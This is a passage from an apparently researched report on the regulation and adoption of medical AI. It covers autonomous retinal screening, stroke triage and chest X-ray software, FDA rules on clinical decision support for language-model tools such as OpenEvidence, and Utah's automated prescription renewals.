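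Hanhart and colleagues call this arrangement exceptional. Most companies that sell medical AI disclaim liability and leave it with physicians, who may have little control over the software. Even with IDx-DR, the contract may not settle every case. For example, the software could give a correct result but the clinic could fail to book the referral, or the clinic could test someone who already has symptoms and should see an eye doctor instead. Hanhart and colleagues consider it unresolved who is liable when autonomous screening misses sight-threatening disease.

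Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for the examination, which clinics bill under code 92229. Goldstein and colleagues describe IDx-DR as the first fully autonomous AI system to have both FDA clearance and a place on Medicare's physician fee schedule. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Closing the Care Gap* (2025), the test also counts towards HEDIS, a set of quality measures for health plans that includes eye examinations for people with diabetes. A clinic can therefore earn money and improve its quality scores without paying a specialist to read the images.

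### Uptake to 2026

Despite these incentives, clinics have been slow to use autonomous screening. Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with IDx-DR, and by February 2026 Digital Diagnostics' news page featured users including Banner Health, SSM Health and a clinic in Utah. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, report that IDx-DR and EyeArt together accounted for less than 0.1% of US diabetic retinopathy screenings.

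Both claims come from companies with a commercial interest, but both could be true if most clinics rarely use the device. About 40 million Americans have diabetes, and fewer than half have the recommended yearly examination, so 0.1% of screenings is fewer than 20,000 a year, or an average of fewer than 20 at each of 1,000 clinics. The number of clinics may also have grown since the 2024 study.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues blame the older products themselves. They say that an IDx-DR examination takes up to 30 minutes, that the desktop camera is hard to fit into a small clinic, and that a quarter of patients need drops that only eye care providers can give. The last point is too strong, since IDx-DR's trial protocol included drops at primary care sites. Still, a clinic may well prefer to avoid them. In their handheld study, Abràmoff and colleagues also named cost, space and staff time as obstacles,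 especially for clinics in poor and rural areas.

The four health centres that Goldstein and colleagues followed went from a combined 89 examinations a month to 174 over a year, which is still only about two per working day at each centre. Two of the centres had an authorised device that needed no specialist, but started without a "clinical champion", a senior clinician who promotes the test and fits it into the staff's routine. After a champion became involved, monthly examinations rose within three months from 8 to 95 at one centre and from 16 to 79 at the other.

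## Imaging software that leaves the reading to a doctor

The FDA authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, on 13 February 2018, two months before IDx-DR. Both products are devices because they analyse medical images. They both took the De Novo route, and their measured accuracy was almost the same. But IDx-DR issues a diagnosis, while ContaCT only notifies a specialist that a scan may need urgent attention, and Viz.ai had to prove much less.

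### Viz.ai's stroke alert

ContaCT checks scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can often reopen the artery, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Usually a radiologist finds the blockage on the scan and phones a specialist.

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *ContaCT* reproduces, the software works alongside this routine. It receives a copy of each CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels. It digitally removes the skull, traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software sends a notification to a specialist's phone.

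The specialist can preview the scan on the phone, but only as compressed images that are not for diagnosis. According to the FDA, the specialist must still review the images on a clinical workstation. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads every scan as usual, including those that triggered no alert.

This arrangement limits the harm from the software's mistakes. In the FDA's analysis, a false alarm takes a little of the specialist's time and does not affect the patient. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist should still find it as soon as they would have without the software.

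That reasoning assumes that radiologists read a scan just as carefully when they get no alert. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) note in *The clinician-AI interface* that the FDA later wrote to remind health care providers that such software does not diagnose blockages and cannot rule them out. The agency may have suspected that some hospitals were treating the lack of an alert as reassurance.

### What each kind of product has to prove

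Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans from two US sites. Neuroradiologists identified a blockage in about half of them. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. IDx-DR had nearly identical figures, but they came from a trial with new patients. Viz.ai could also leave out scans with missing slices, metal artefacts or badly timed dye, while IDx had to account for patients whose photographs were unusable.

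Viz.ai also had to show that its alerts could save time. For 44 of the blockages that ContaCT detected, the hospital's report recorded when the radiologist had told the specialist. Radiologists did so an average of 59 minutes after the scan, compared with 7 minutes for the software, which was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The comparison did not measure how quickly a specialist would act on an alert.

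Viz.ai did not test ContaCT in a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. The FDA explains in its summary that ContaCT has no diagnostic output beyond the notification.

Detection aids mark suspicious places on the image while a doctor is reading it. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared one such aid, DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, in September 2026. The FDA's regulation for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2070, requires evidence that the software improves the reader's performance, as well as data on the software alone.

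| | Triage | Detection aid | Autonomous diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ContaCT | DeepHealth's chest X-ray software | IDx-DR |
| Output | An alert about a scan | Marks on the image | A result and an instruction |
| Who reads the image | A radiologist, as usual | The doctor using the software | Nobody |
| Main evidence | Accuracy on stored scans and time saved | Doctors' accuracy with the software, and the software's own accuracy | Accuracy of the whole process with new patients in ordinary clinics |

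Autonomy only partly explains these differences. IDx's trial had to test photographs that beginners took, whereas ContaCT analyzes scans that hospital staff have already made. But Viz.ai, unlike IDx, could rely on the radiologist to catch what its software missed.

Published evidence on how doctors perform with imaging software is rare. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 56 devices (8%) were tested with a human user, and 33 (5%) were tested prospectively. Many of the 717 devices are scanners, triage tools or general image-processing programs that may not need a reader study, so the low figures do not mean that detection aids go without one.

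Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence on usability, such as clinicians' feedback or how the software fits into their work. They found it in 136 of 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025, after excluding 586 summaries with nothing relevant to their criteria. The share fell from 36% in 2021 to 16% in 2025. Companies may have given the FDA more usability evidence, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see it in the public summaries.

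### How many products work without a reader

By June 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations, 1,230 of them in radiology (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). About a quarter of all entries were scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. Alshahrani did not sort the devices by autonomy, and the counts sorted that way are older.

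McNamara and colleagues classified image-reading products by the clinician's role. They read the public summary of every product under ten FDA product codes for software that helps to interpret images, and two researchers checked each one. They found 104 products that the FDA had authorised between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage software made up 59% and detection aids 19%. Most of the others helped a doctor with diagnosis. Only one application, screening for diabetic retinopathy, worked without a clinician reading the image.

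*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) also covers 104 devices, authorised between May 2021 and April 2023, but its results are very different. It classifies 52% as assistive, 27% as "autonomous information" and 21% as "autonomous decision". Definitions probably account for much of the gap. This study calls a device assistive if the user must confirm or approve its output. Nobody approves a triage alert before it goes out, so a triage tool could count as autonomous even though a radiologist reads every scan. McNamara and colleagues' count is the better guide to whether a clinician interprets the image before it affects care, though it leaves out general image-processing software.

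The FDA's rules probably explain some of triage software's popularity. By June 2026, 85 later 510(k) clearances had used ContaCT's product code, four times as many as for any other De Novo product on the list. Some of these are repeat clearances. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries on the FDA's list but only six product names, mostly because it had its triage software cleared separately for different findings.

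Software in this category may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue. Even if a program has located a suspected bleed, it cannot show the radiologist where it is, which arguably makes it less useful to the doctor. A company with software good enough to clear normal scans would need a different category, and probably a new De Novo request, before the software could remove those scans from the queue.

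### ChestLink, which reports some X-rays alone

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, software that does remove scans from the queue. By July 2022 it had a CE certificate, which allows a device onto the European market. According to Sectra's current product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink writes and signs the report itself if it finds nothing abnormal on an adult chest X-ray. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist, with labels and overlays for up to 75 kinds of finding.

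ChestLink can be cautious because a radiologist reads every X-ray it doesn't clear. Oxipit (2022) reports that in a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, ChestLink sent 99.8% of the abnormal ones to a radiologist, cleared 36.4% of the normal ones and missed no critical findings.

Researchers in Denmark tested ChestLink on older X-rays from 1,529 patients. The X-rays were abnormal for 1,100 patients and normal for 429. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the software could have taken up to 28% of the normal X-rays off radiologists' lists. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said the team found no X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake.

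*Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* (Hall, 2023) compares ChestLink with the radiologists who originally reported these X-rays. The comparison favors the software because a radiologist has to decide what each X-ray shows, while ChestLink can refer every doubtful case to someone else. It referred at least 72% of the normal X-rays.

The reduction in radiologists' work is therefore modest. Clinicians had judged the X-ray normal in 37,048 (45%) of the 82,761 chest X-ray reports used in a British study of ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. If the software cleared 28% to 36% of the normal X-rays in a similar mix, radiologists would have about 13% to 16% fewer X-rays to read.

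Hospitals introduce ChestLink in stages. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends first running it on a hospital's past X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The software then drafts reports that hospital and company staff monitor, before it issues any alone. Sectra's listing recommends the autonomous version to hospitals that already use ChestLink semi-autonomously, which suggests that some customers have stopped at the supervised stage. It is unclear how many have gone further.

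ChestLink has not reached the United States. In 2022 Oxipit hoped to seek FDA approval after European hospitals had begun to use the software autonomously, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. The Swedish imaging company Sectra announced in March 2026 that it was buying Oxipit and would keep selling its products in Europe while pursuing approvals elsewhere (Sectra, 2026). By late 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any product that signs off radiology scans without a radiologist.

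Europe may now have a second such product. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says the company Vara received a CE certificate in September for software that reports normal screening mammograms autonomously.

### Swedish mammography with fewer readings

Software can save radiologists a great deal of time even if a radiologist still reads every image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

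Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the software group, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

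That saving is far larger than the 13% to 16% estimated for ChestLink, and it did not require trusting the software to clear a patient alone. A developer may reasonably conclude that an assistive product is the better business. But the saving came mostly from replacing two readings with one. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a screening mammogram, so saving a whole reading there would mean having no radiologist read it.

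### Why so few products work alone

Most imaging software is assistive in Europe, as it is in the United States, even though Oxipit has been able to sell an autonomous product in Europe since 2022. Europe has a few autonomous products that the United States lacks, but they should be much more common there if FDA rules were the main obstacle. This suggests that other causes matter, though the comparison is only a partial test because European regulators also demand strong evidence for autonomous software.

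One is that the task is technically hard. ContaCT and IDx-DR each look for one condition, but software that clears a chest X-ray has to rule out dozens. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* describes a test at two Dutch hospitals in which an AI system on a cautious setting classified 314 of 1,670 X-rays as normal. Of those 314, 60 were actually abnormal. They made up 5% of the abnormal X-rays in the study, and no radiologist would have seen them if the system had been working alone. In the Finnish study, ChestLink wrongly cleared only 0.2% of abnormal X-rays. The studies may have defined "abnormal" differently, but the gap suggests that few systems are ready for this task.

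Newer software can do more of the reading. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two products that interpret a whole chest X-ray and draft the report for a radiologist to review. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that Aidoc's First Read also drafts report text but leaves final approval to the radiologist. These companies still have a doctor review the results, even though their software attempts most of the doctor's task. They may doubt the software's reliability, want an easier regulatory review or be giving radiologists what they ask for.

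Liability also gives developers a reason to make their software assistive. *From resistance to reliance* reports interviews with 18 radiologists, nine of whom were willing to take full responsibility for errors involving AI. Four thought developers should be accountable, particularly when software works without supervision. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The developer of an assistive product can therefore leave much of the legal risk with doctors who already expect to bear it. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for IDx-DR's misdiagnoses, but a company that did the same for chest X-ray software could face a claim over any lung cancer the software missed.

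Fifteen of the 18 radiologists interviewed stressed human oversight, and several warned against sending AI results to patients or other doctors without a radiologist's review. Eighteen interviews are too few to show what the whole profession thinks, but radiologists' views matter because hospitals are likely to consult them before buying imaging software. By contrast, IDx-DR's customers are mostly primary care clinics with nobody on staff who reads retinal photographs, so the software does not take over a colleague's work. This may be one reason autonomous software succeeded first in retinal screening.

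The evidence on payment is more mixed. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that US billing codes class software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to how much of the clinician's work it does. Medicare pays for autonomous retinal screening, so a diagnosis can be paid for even if no clinician reads the image. But a radiologist who earns a fee for each scan may lose money if software reads the normal ones, while a hospital that pays its radiologists a salary would save their time.

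Developers have said little publicly about why they choose assistive designs. The closest evidence is the *2023 Industry Perceptions Survey on AI Adoption and Return on Investment* (2023), sponsored by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Respondents still found it hard to get insurers to pay for imaging AI, so they looked for returns in extra hospital procedures and more productive radiologists. A stroke alert can lead to extra procedures by bringing a hospital more patients for clot removal. Respondents also often said that more complex AI had better prospects outside the United States. US regulation could explain this view, but payment could explain it equally well.

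The FDA's rules explain how assistive products are designed better than they explain why radiologists read the scans. A triage program leaves the image unmarked because the rules for its category require it, but radiologists also read most scans in Europe, where the rules are different.

### The petition to exempt imaging software from 510(k)

On 22 October 2025 the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt some imaging software from 510(k) premarket review. The petition covered triage tools, detection aids and two kinds of diagnostic aid. It built on a proposal from the first Trump administration, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

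The exemption would have been partial. To sell a new detection or diagnostic aid without a 510(k), for example, a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance for such a product, a plan for monitoring the new product after sale, and transparency and training measures. The special controls for each type of device would have stayed in force, but the FDA would no longer have checked the company's evidence before sale.

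All four types of software leave the reading to a doctor. The exemption would therefore have made assistive products cheaper to bring to market without changing the cost of autonomous ones, giving companies a stronger reason to keep a doctor in the process.

The petition drew more than 45 public comments, most of them opposed. The American College of Radiology warned that companies with little regulatory experience might misjudge whether they qualified for the exemption (Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

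Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA did not accept one clearance as proof that a company can develop its next product properly. The agency had looked at all the 510(k)s it cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, for reasons that included flawed performance tests or poor results, even though many of the companies already had a similar authorised product. It also said that a test suitable for software that finds lesions may not suit software that scores a lesion the doctor has already found.

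The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe or effective, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often doesn't know whether the patient has the disease until after the software's mistake has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to tell whether the software has flagged a cancer or a harmless spot.

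This objection also applies to much of the software that Congress excluded from the device definition. A doctor who reads a well-explained drug recommendation may not learn for weeks whether it was right. Checking the reasons for one recommendation differs from noticing that a product has become less accurate, so the FDA's position does not contradict Criterion 4. But that difference also makes clinician review a poor substitute for testing a product's accuracy.

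The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes its future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make those updates without a new 510(k) for each one. Harrison.ai has continued to seek FDA authorisation in the usual way, and in November 2026 it announced a Breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)).

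## Language-model tools that doctors are expected to check

OpenEvidence is a free service that uses a language model to answer clinicians' medical questions, with references to published research. Unlike software that reads scans, such a tool can fall outside the definition of a medical device, depending largely on whether a doctor can review its advice.

### How clinicians use OpenEvidence

A study published in JAMA in October 2026 covered about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and together they submitted 270 million queries. In its app listing, OpenEvidence claims that more than 40% of US physicians use it on an average day.

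The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and found that about 52% concerned clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% of the questions, or roughly 89 million, were about treatment and 13.9% were about diagnosis. It also reports that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions, depending on their specialty, fell outside their own field. Shapiro and Newberger worried in 2017 about this kind of user, such as a cardiologist asking about a skin disease.

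The study measured use but did not check whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

### Decision support or reference work

OpenEvidence's marketing and access rules fit the exclusion well. The company advertises its app as "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals" and promises that every answer cites its sources and draws on peer-reviewed literature. Users need an NPI, the identification number that the US government gives health care providers.

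OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) states that the service is for "educational and informational purposes only". The company does not intend it to diagnose, recommend a particular therapy or replace clinical judgement, and the user is "solely responsible" for evaluating the information. In September 2025, OpenEvidence's website still called the product "an experimental technology demonstrator".

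These descriptions suggest two different ways to stay outside device law. Decision support software can meet the four criteria, which are written for software that supports or gives recommendations, while a textbook falls outside because its publisher does not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone. A company can try to rely on both, but a disclaimer that its product recommends no therapy would probably help little if the company sells the product as decision support and it answers questions about which therapy to use.

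Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reports that OpenEvidence now offers all US health systems and practices a version that connects to their electronic records, with no licence or integration fee. This version can combine guidelines and trial results with facts from the patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings. At Cedars-Sinai, one of the hospital systems that helped design it, more than 60% of queries drew on the record six months after launch. The 2025 terms warn users not to rely on the content to judge whether a treatment is safe or effective for a specific individual, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that uses that individual's record.

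The clinician-only login and the citations may exist for reasons other than the exclusion. The terms also mention advertising, sponsored programmes, market research and the sale of non-personal usage data. A company that offers a free product with advertising has other reasons to verify that its users are clinicians, and doctors would probably want to see sources whatever the law required.

### The four criteria and one answer

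Suppose a family doctor tells such a tool that a patient is 38 weeks pregnant and has a bladder infection, and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. The tool recommends nitrofurantoin and cites a real trial in which the drug cleared these infections in pregnant women. It reports the result correctly, but all the women in the trial were in mid-pregnancy. Nitrofurantoin's US labelling rules out the drug from 38 weeks because it could destroy the newborn's red blood cells.

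The tool meets Criterion 1 here because the doctor typed ordinary facts. The criterion is harder to meet if the tool is connected to the patient's record. Years of clinic blood pressure readings are probably acceptable, but if the patient has been in hospital, the record may also hold hourly readings, which the FDA counts as a pattern.

Criterion 2 is easier to apply to a tool's literature search than to the answer it writes. The FDA's exempt examples include software that matches a patient's information to published papers on related topics, which is close to what OpenEvidence does when it searches the literature. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it receives the cited papers, and parts of its answer may come from that training. The FDA expects information such as studies and guidelines to be "independently verified and validated as accurate". It would still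 regulate a program that drafted a diagnosis for a radiology report using information that could not be traced to accepted sources. On a strict reading, a sentence that the model wrote from its training could fail Criterion 2, and the doctor cannot tell which sentences those are.

Criterion 3 does not rule out patient-specific advice. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers software that drafts a treatment plan, with possible drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises it. But the policy applies only when just one option is clinically appropriate. The developer of a program that only recommends antibiotics can work out in advance when that is true, but the developer of a tool that accepts any question has to rely on the model to determine this, and in this example the model was wrong.

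Criterion 4 is difficult for such a broad product to meet. The mammography follow-up program had only one task, and the FDA still found the description of its data inadequate. OpenEvidence's app listing claims to cover 160 specialties and more than 1,000 diseases and therapeutic areas, and describing each adequately would require a very long document.

Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The result is impressive, but it gives little indication of how often the tool would choose the wrong antibiotic in late pregnancy.

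### What the basis of an answer is

The basis of the nitrofurantoin recommendation could be the cited trial, the facts about the patient or the model's computation. Even if the computation does not count, as the FDA's examples suggest, a doctor who checked only whether the trial and the patient's facts were accurate would miss the mistake, which is applying that trial to this patient. The trial exists and found what the tool reported, and the patient is 38 weeks pregnant.

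The FDA's kidney-disease program shows how it matches a patient to a guideline, so a nephrologist can repeat the matching in a minute or two. A language model can go from a source to advice without following any written rule, so the doctor may have no such step to repeat.

The doctor can still review the advice independently by checking which women the trial enrolled, looking up the labelling and thinking the case through. But this takes about as long as answering the question without the tool, and most doctors presumably use the tool to save that time.

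Omissions are harder for the doctor to catch, because citations lead only to evidence the tool found and not to a warning it left out. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". A developer can check this for a program with five inputs, but can hardly do so for one that selects from the whole medical literature each time.

The editorial that accompanied the JAMA study also warned that a tool may misinterpret a source it cites, or cite one that does not apply to the patient, according to *OpenEvidence*. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes an OpenEvidence feature that rates the cited literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging the quality of medical evidence. This would help a doctor discount a weak study. But in the pregnancy example, the feature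 could correctly give the trial a high rating and the advice would still be dangerous.

Google researchers have measured how well language models turn medical guidance into advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 3,200 patient scenarios based on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They then asked Google's Gemini models what to do in each case. Another language model, which they had calibrated against physicians' ratings, graded the answers.

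Web search raised the share of answers that followed the guidance by only 0.8 percentage points on average, but by 4.6 points where the guidance had recently changed. Supplying the right source did not ensure that a model used it well. Models given the reference text did consistently worse with the full article than with condensed excerpts. Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models kept to outdated knowledge from their training even when given newer guidance, or followed a flawed text too readily.

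These results concern Google's own models, and they measure whether advice followed the guidance, not whether citations were accurate. They also suggest why doctors like such tools. Nine primary care physicians followed the guidance in 50.5% of 200 scenarios without the AI. After seeing its recommendations, they followed the guidance in 70.0%, largely because they left out fewer steps.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the step from evidence to advice easier to inspect. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, they object that a language-model agent "just outputs text". Their system, Decision2Care, instead gives a probability for every option at each stage of a patient's assessment. It diagnosed 546 emergency admissions with 86.5% accuracy in a median of 2.2 seconds. Language-model agents scored between 86.1% and 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds. In the four cases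 where Decision2Care was confident and wrong, the researchers traced each decision to a single imaging report.

A doctor who knew that one report had settled the diagnosis would know what to reread. But the researchers already knew which answers were wrong when they did this tracing, and a doctor on duty would not. Much emergency advice would also fail Criterion 4 because it is time-critical, so a system that was easier to review could still count as a device.

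### Whether a model can stay within the limits

A developer might try to keep a language model outside the device definition by instructing it to give only advice that the exclusion permits. In March 2025 Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter published *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, a test of this approach on two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3.

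Weissman described the design in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In each scenario, a clinician entered information about a case, asked for advice, and asked again as the case developed. The researchers gave the models one or several examples of answers that would count as non-device support under the FDA's guidance. Because a language model can answer the same question differently, they ran every combination of inputs five times and recorded the proportion of answers that met their criteria.

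Despite the examples, the models gave device-like advice in a wide range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies. In one cardiac emergency, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires training.

Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The researchers used the FDA's 2022 guidance. Under its 2026 policy, the agency would probably not enforce device requirements against some of the answers they counted as device-like. The change matters less for emergencies, which the 2026 policy does not cover.

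In an emergency, though, the instruction is questionable. If any specific advice about a cardiac arrest counts as device-like, a model can comply only by declining to help or answering in generalities. Weissman noted that much of the models' emergency advice matched what bystanders should do, such as performing CPR or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Withholding this advice to fit the exclusion better would be worse for the patient.

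Weissman also objected that nobody has clearly defined a time-critical emergency or what it means to understand the basis of a recommendation. The study applied these concepts without testing whether they are sound.

### One model, several intended uses

The developer decides what task most medical software performs, but a chat tool's task depends on what the user asks. The table applies the FDA's criteria to six requests about the pregnant patient, treating each as if it were a separate software function.

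| Request | Probable status |
|---|---|
| The doctor asks for studies of antibiotics for bladder infections in pregnancy | Not a device |
| The doctor asks for a list of suitable antibiotics for this patient | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| The doctor asks for the single best antibiotic | Legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is appropriate and the other criteria are met |
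| The patient now has a high fever and very low blood pressure, and the doctor asks what to do first | A device, because the decision is time-critical |
| The doctor uploads an ultrasound image of the patient's kidneys and asks what it shows | A device, because the software analyses a medical image |
| The patient asks which antibiotic to take | A device, because the user is not a clinician |

The same model could answer all six within a few minutes. The FDA assesses software one function at a time, which works if the developer can list the functions. The developer of a chat tool can state its intended uses, but a doctor whose patient deteriorates will probably type the next question into the same tool, even if it falls outside those uses.

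A developer can easily build some of the limits into a product, for example by verifying that users are clinicians and refusing to accept images. Recognising an emergency from a few lines of text is harder, and Weissman's results suggest that examples in the prompt are not enough to keep answers within the limits. In its terms, OpenEvidence tells people not to use the content in a life-threatening situation, but that sentence is addressed to patients, not to the doctors treating them.

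General-purpose chatbots benefit from a rule based on intended use. The UK regulator took a similar approach in MedRegs' *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considered a general model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general models carry warnings against using them for clinical decisions, although members of the public increasingly do.

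A company that adapts its model for doctors, adds citations and checks users' credentials gives the FDA much more evidence of a medical purpose than one that offers a general chatbot with similar medical knowledge and a disclaimer. The product adapted for doctors is probably safer for them to use, but its developer faces more regulatory risk and has to rely on the exclusion, which gives companies an incentive to offer the general chatbot instead.

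Weissman told Penn LDI that there were several alternatives. Developers could find better ways to confine a model to its authorised uses, much as many already restrict models to stop them reproducing copyrighted text. Regulators could set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. The FDA could also create a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one disease. Weissman thought this would probably be easier than confining a model to a single use, but he doubted that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope.

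### No authorised generative AI device

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, according to a government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive. It appears not to have authorised any by early December either. The agency was still gathering views on how to regulate these products, through a discussion paper published on 18 August (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, health care providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments.

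Some companies with generative products are nevertheless working with the FDA. Besides the radiology tools that draft reports, the agency has given a Breakthrough designation to a Modella AI product that analyses pathology images and clinical data. It has also admitted generative products to TEMPO, a pilot programme in which companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Patients can therefore receive treatment from a generative product under an FDA programme, although the agency has not yet authorised any such product.

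Many other companies are avoiding device regulation, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman. She told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers are focusing on work such as administrative tasks and following up on established guidelines until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". This is fairly direct evidence that the boundary affects what companies build. However, Friedman named no product, and she described companies put off by uncertainty about device regulation, which is a different motive from wanting the lighter regulation that comes with clinician review.

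Health care providers are questioning how much checking they should have to do. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported in October that provider groups wanted the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. OpenEvidence's terms leave clinicians to evaluate each answer. Evaluating one answer differs from evaluating a whole product, but a doctor who does not know how often a tool is wrong has little idea how carefully to check its recommendations.

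## Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed Doctronic, which offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, to phase out the clinician's check that OpenEvidence relies on. Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has handled prescription renewal requests, mostly for chronic conditions. Under the plan, a doctor first approves every renewal, later checks each one after it goes to the pharmacy, and finally reviews only a sample.

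### What Utah agreed to waive

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under the Utah Code, the office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which lets a company use AI in a way that a law or rule might otherwise prevent. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more. The service was still running in November 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

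The state's Division of Professional Licensing, the third party to the agreement, promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal. It also promises not to discipline a clinician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deals with the patient, so a prescription can carry a doctor's name without any doctor having considered it.

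The waiver covers only state licensing and telehealth rules. Federal law still applies, patients can still sue, and Doctronic must get any federal permits it needs.

### How a renewal works

The patient creates an account, verifies their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches. It then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

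Next, the software asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and, if a renewal seems appropriate, sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic.

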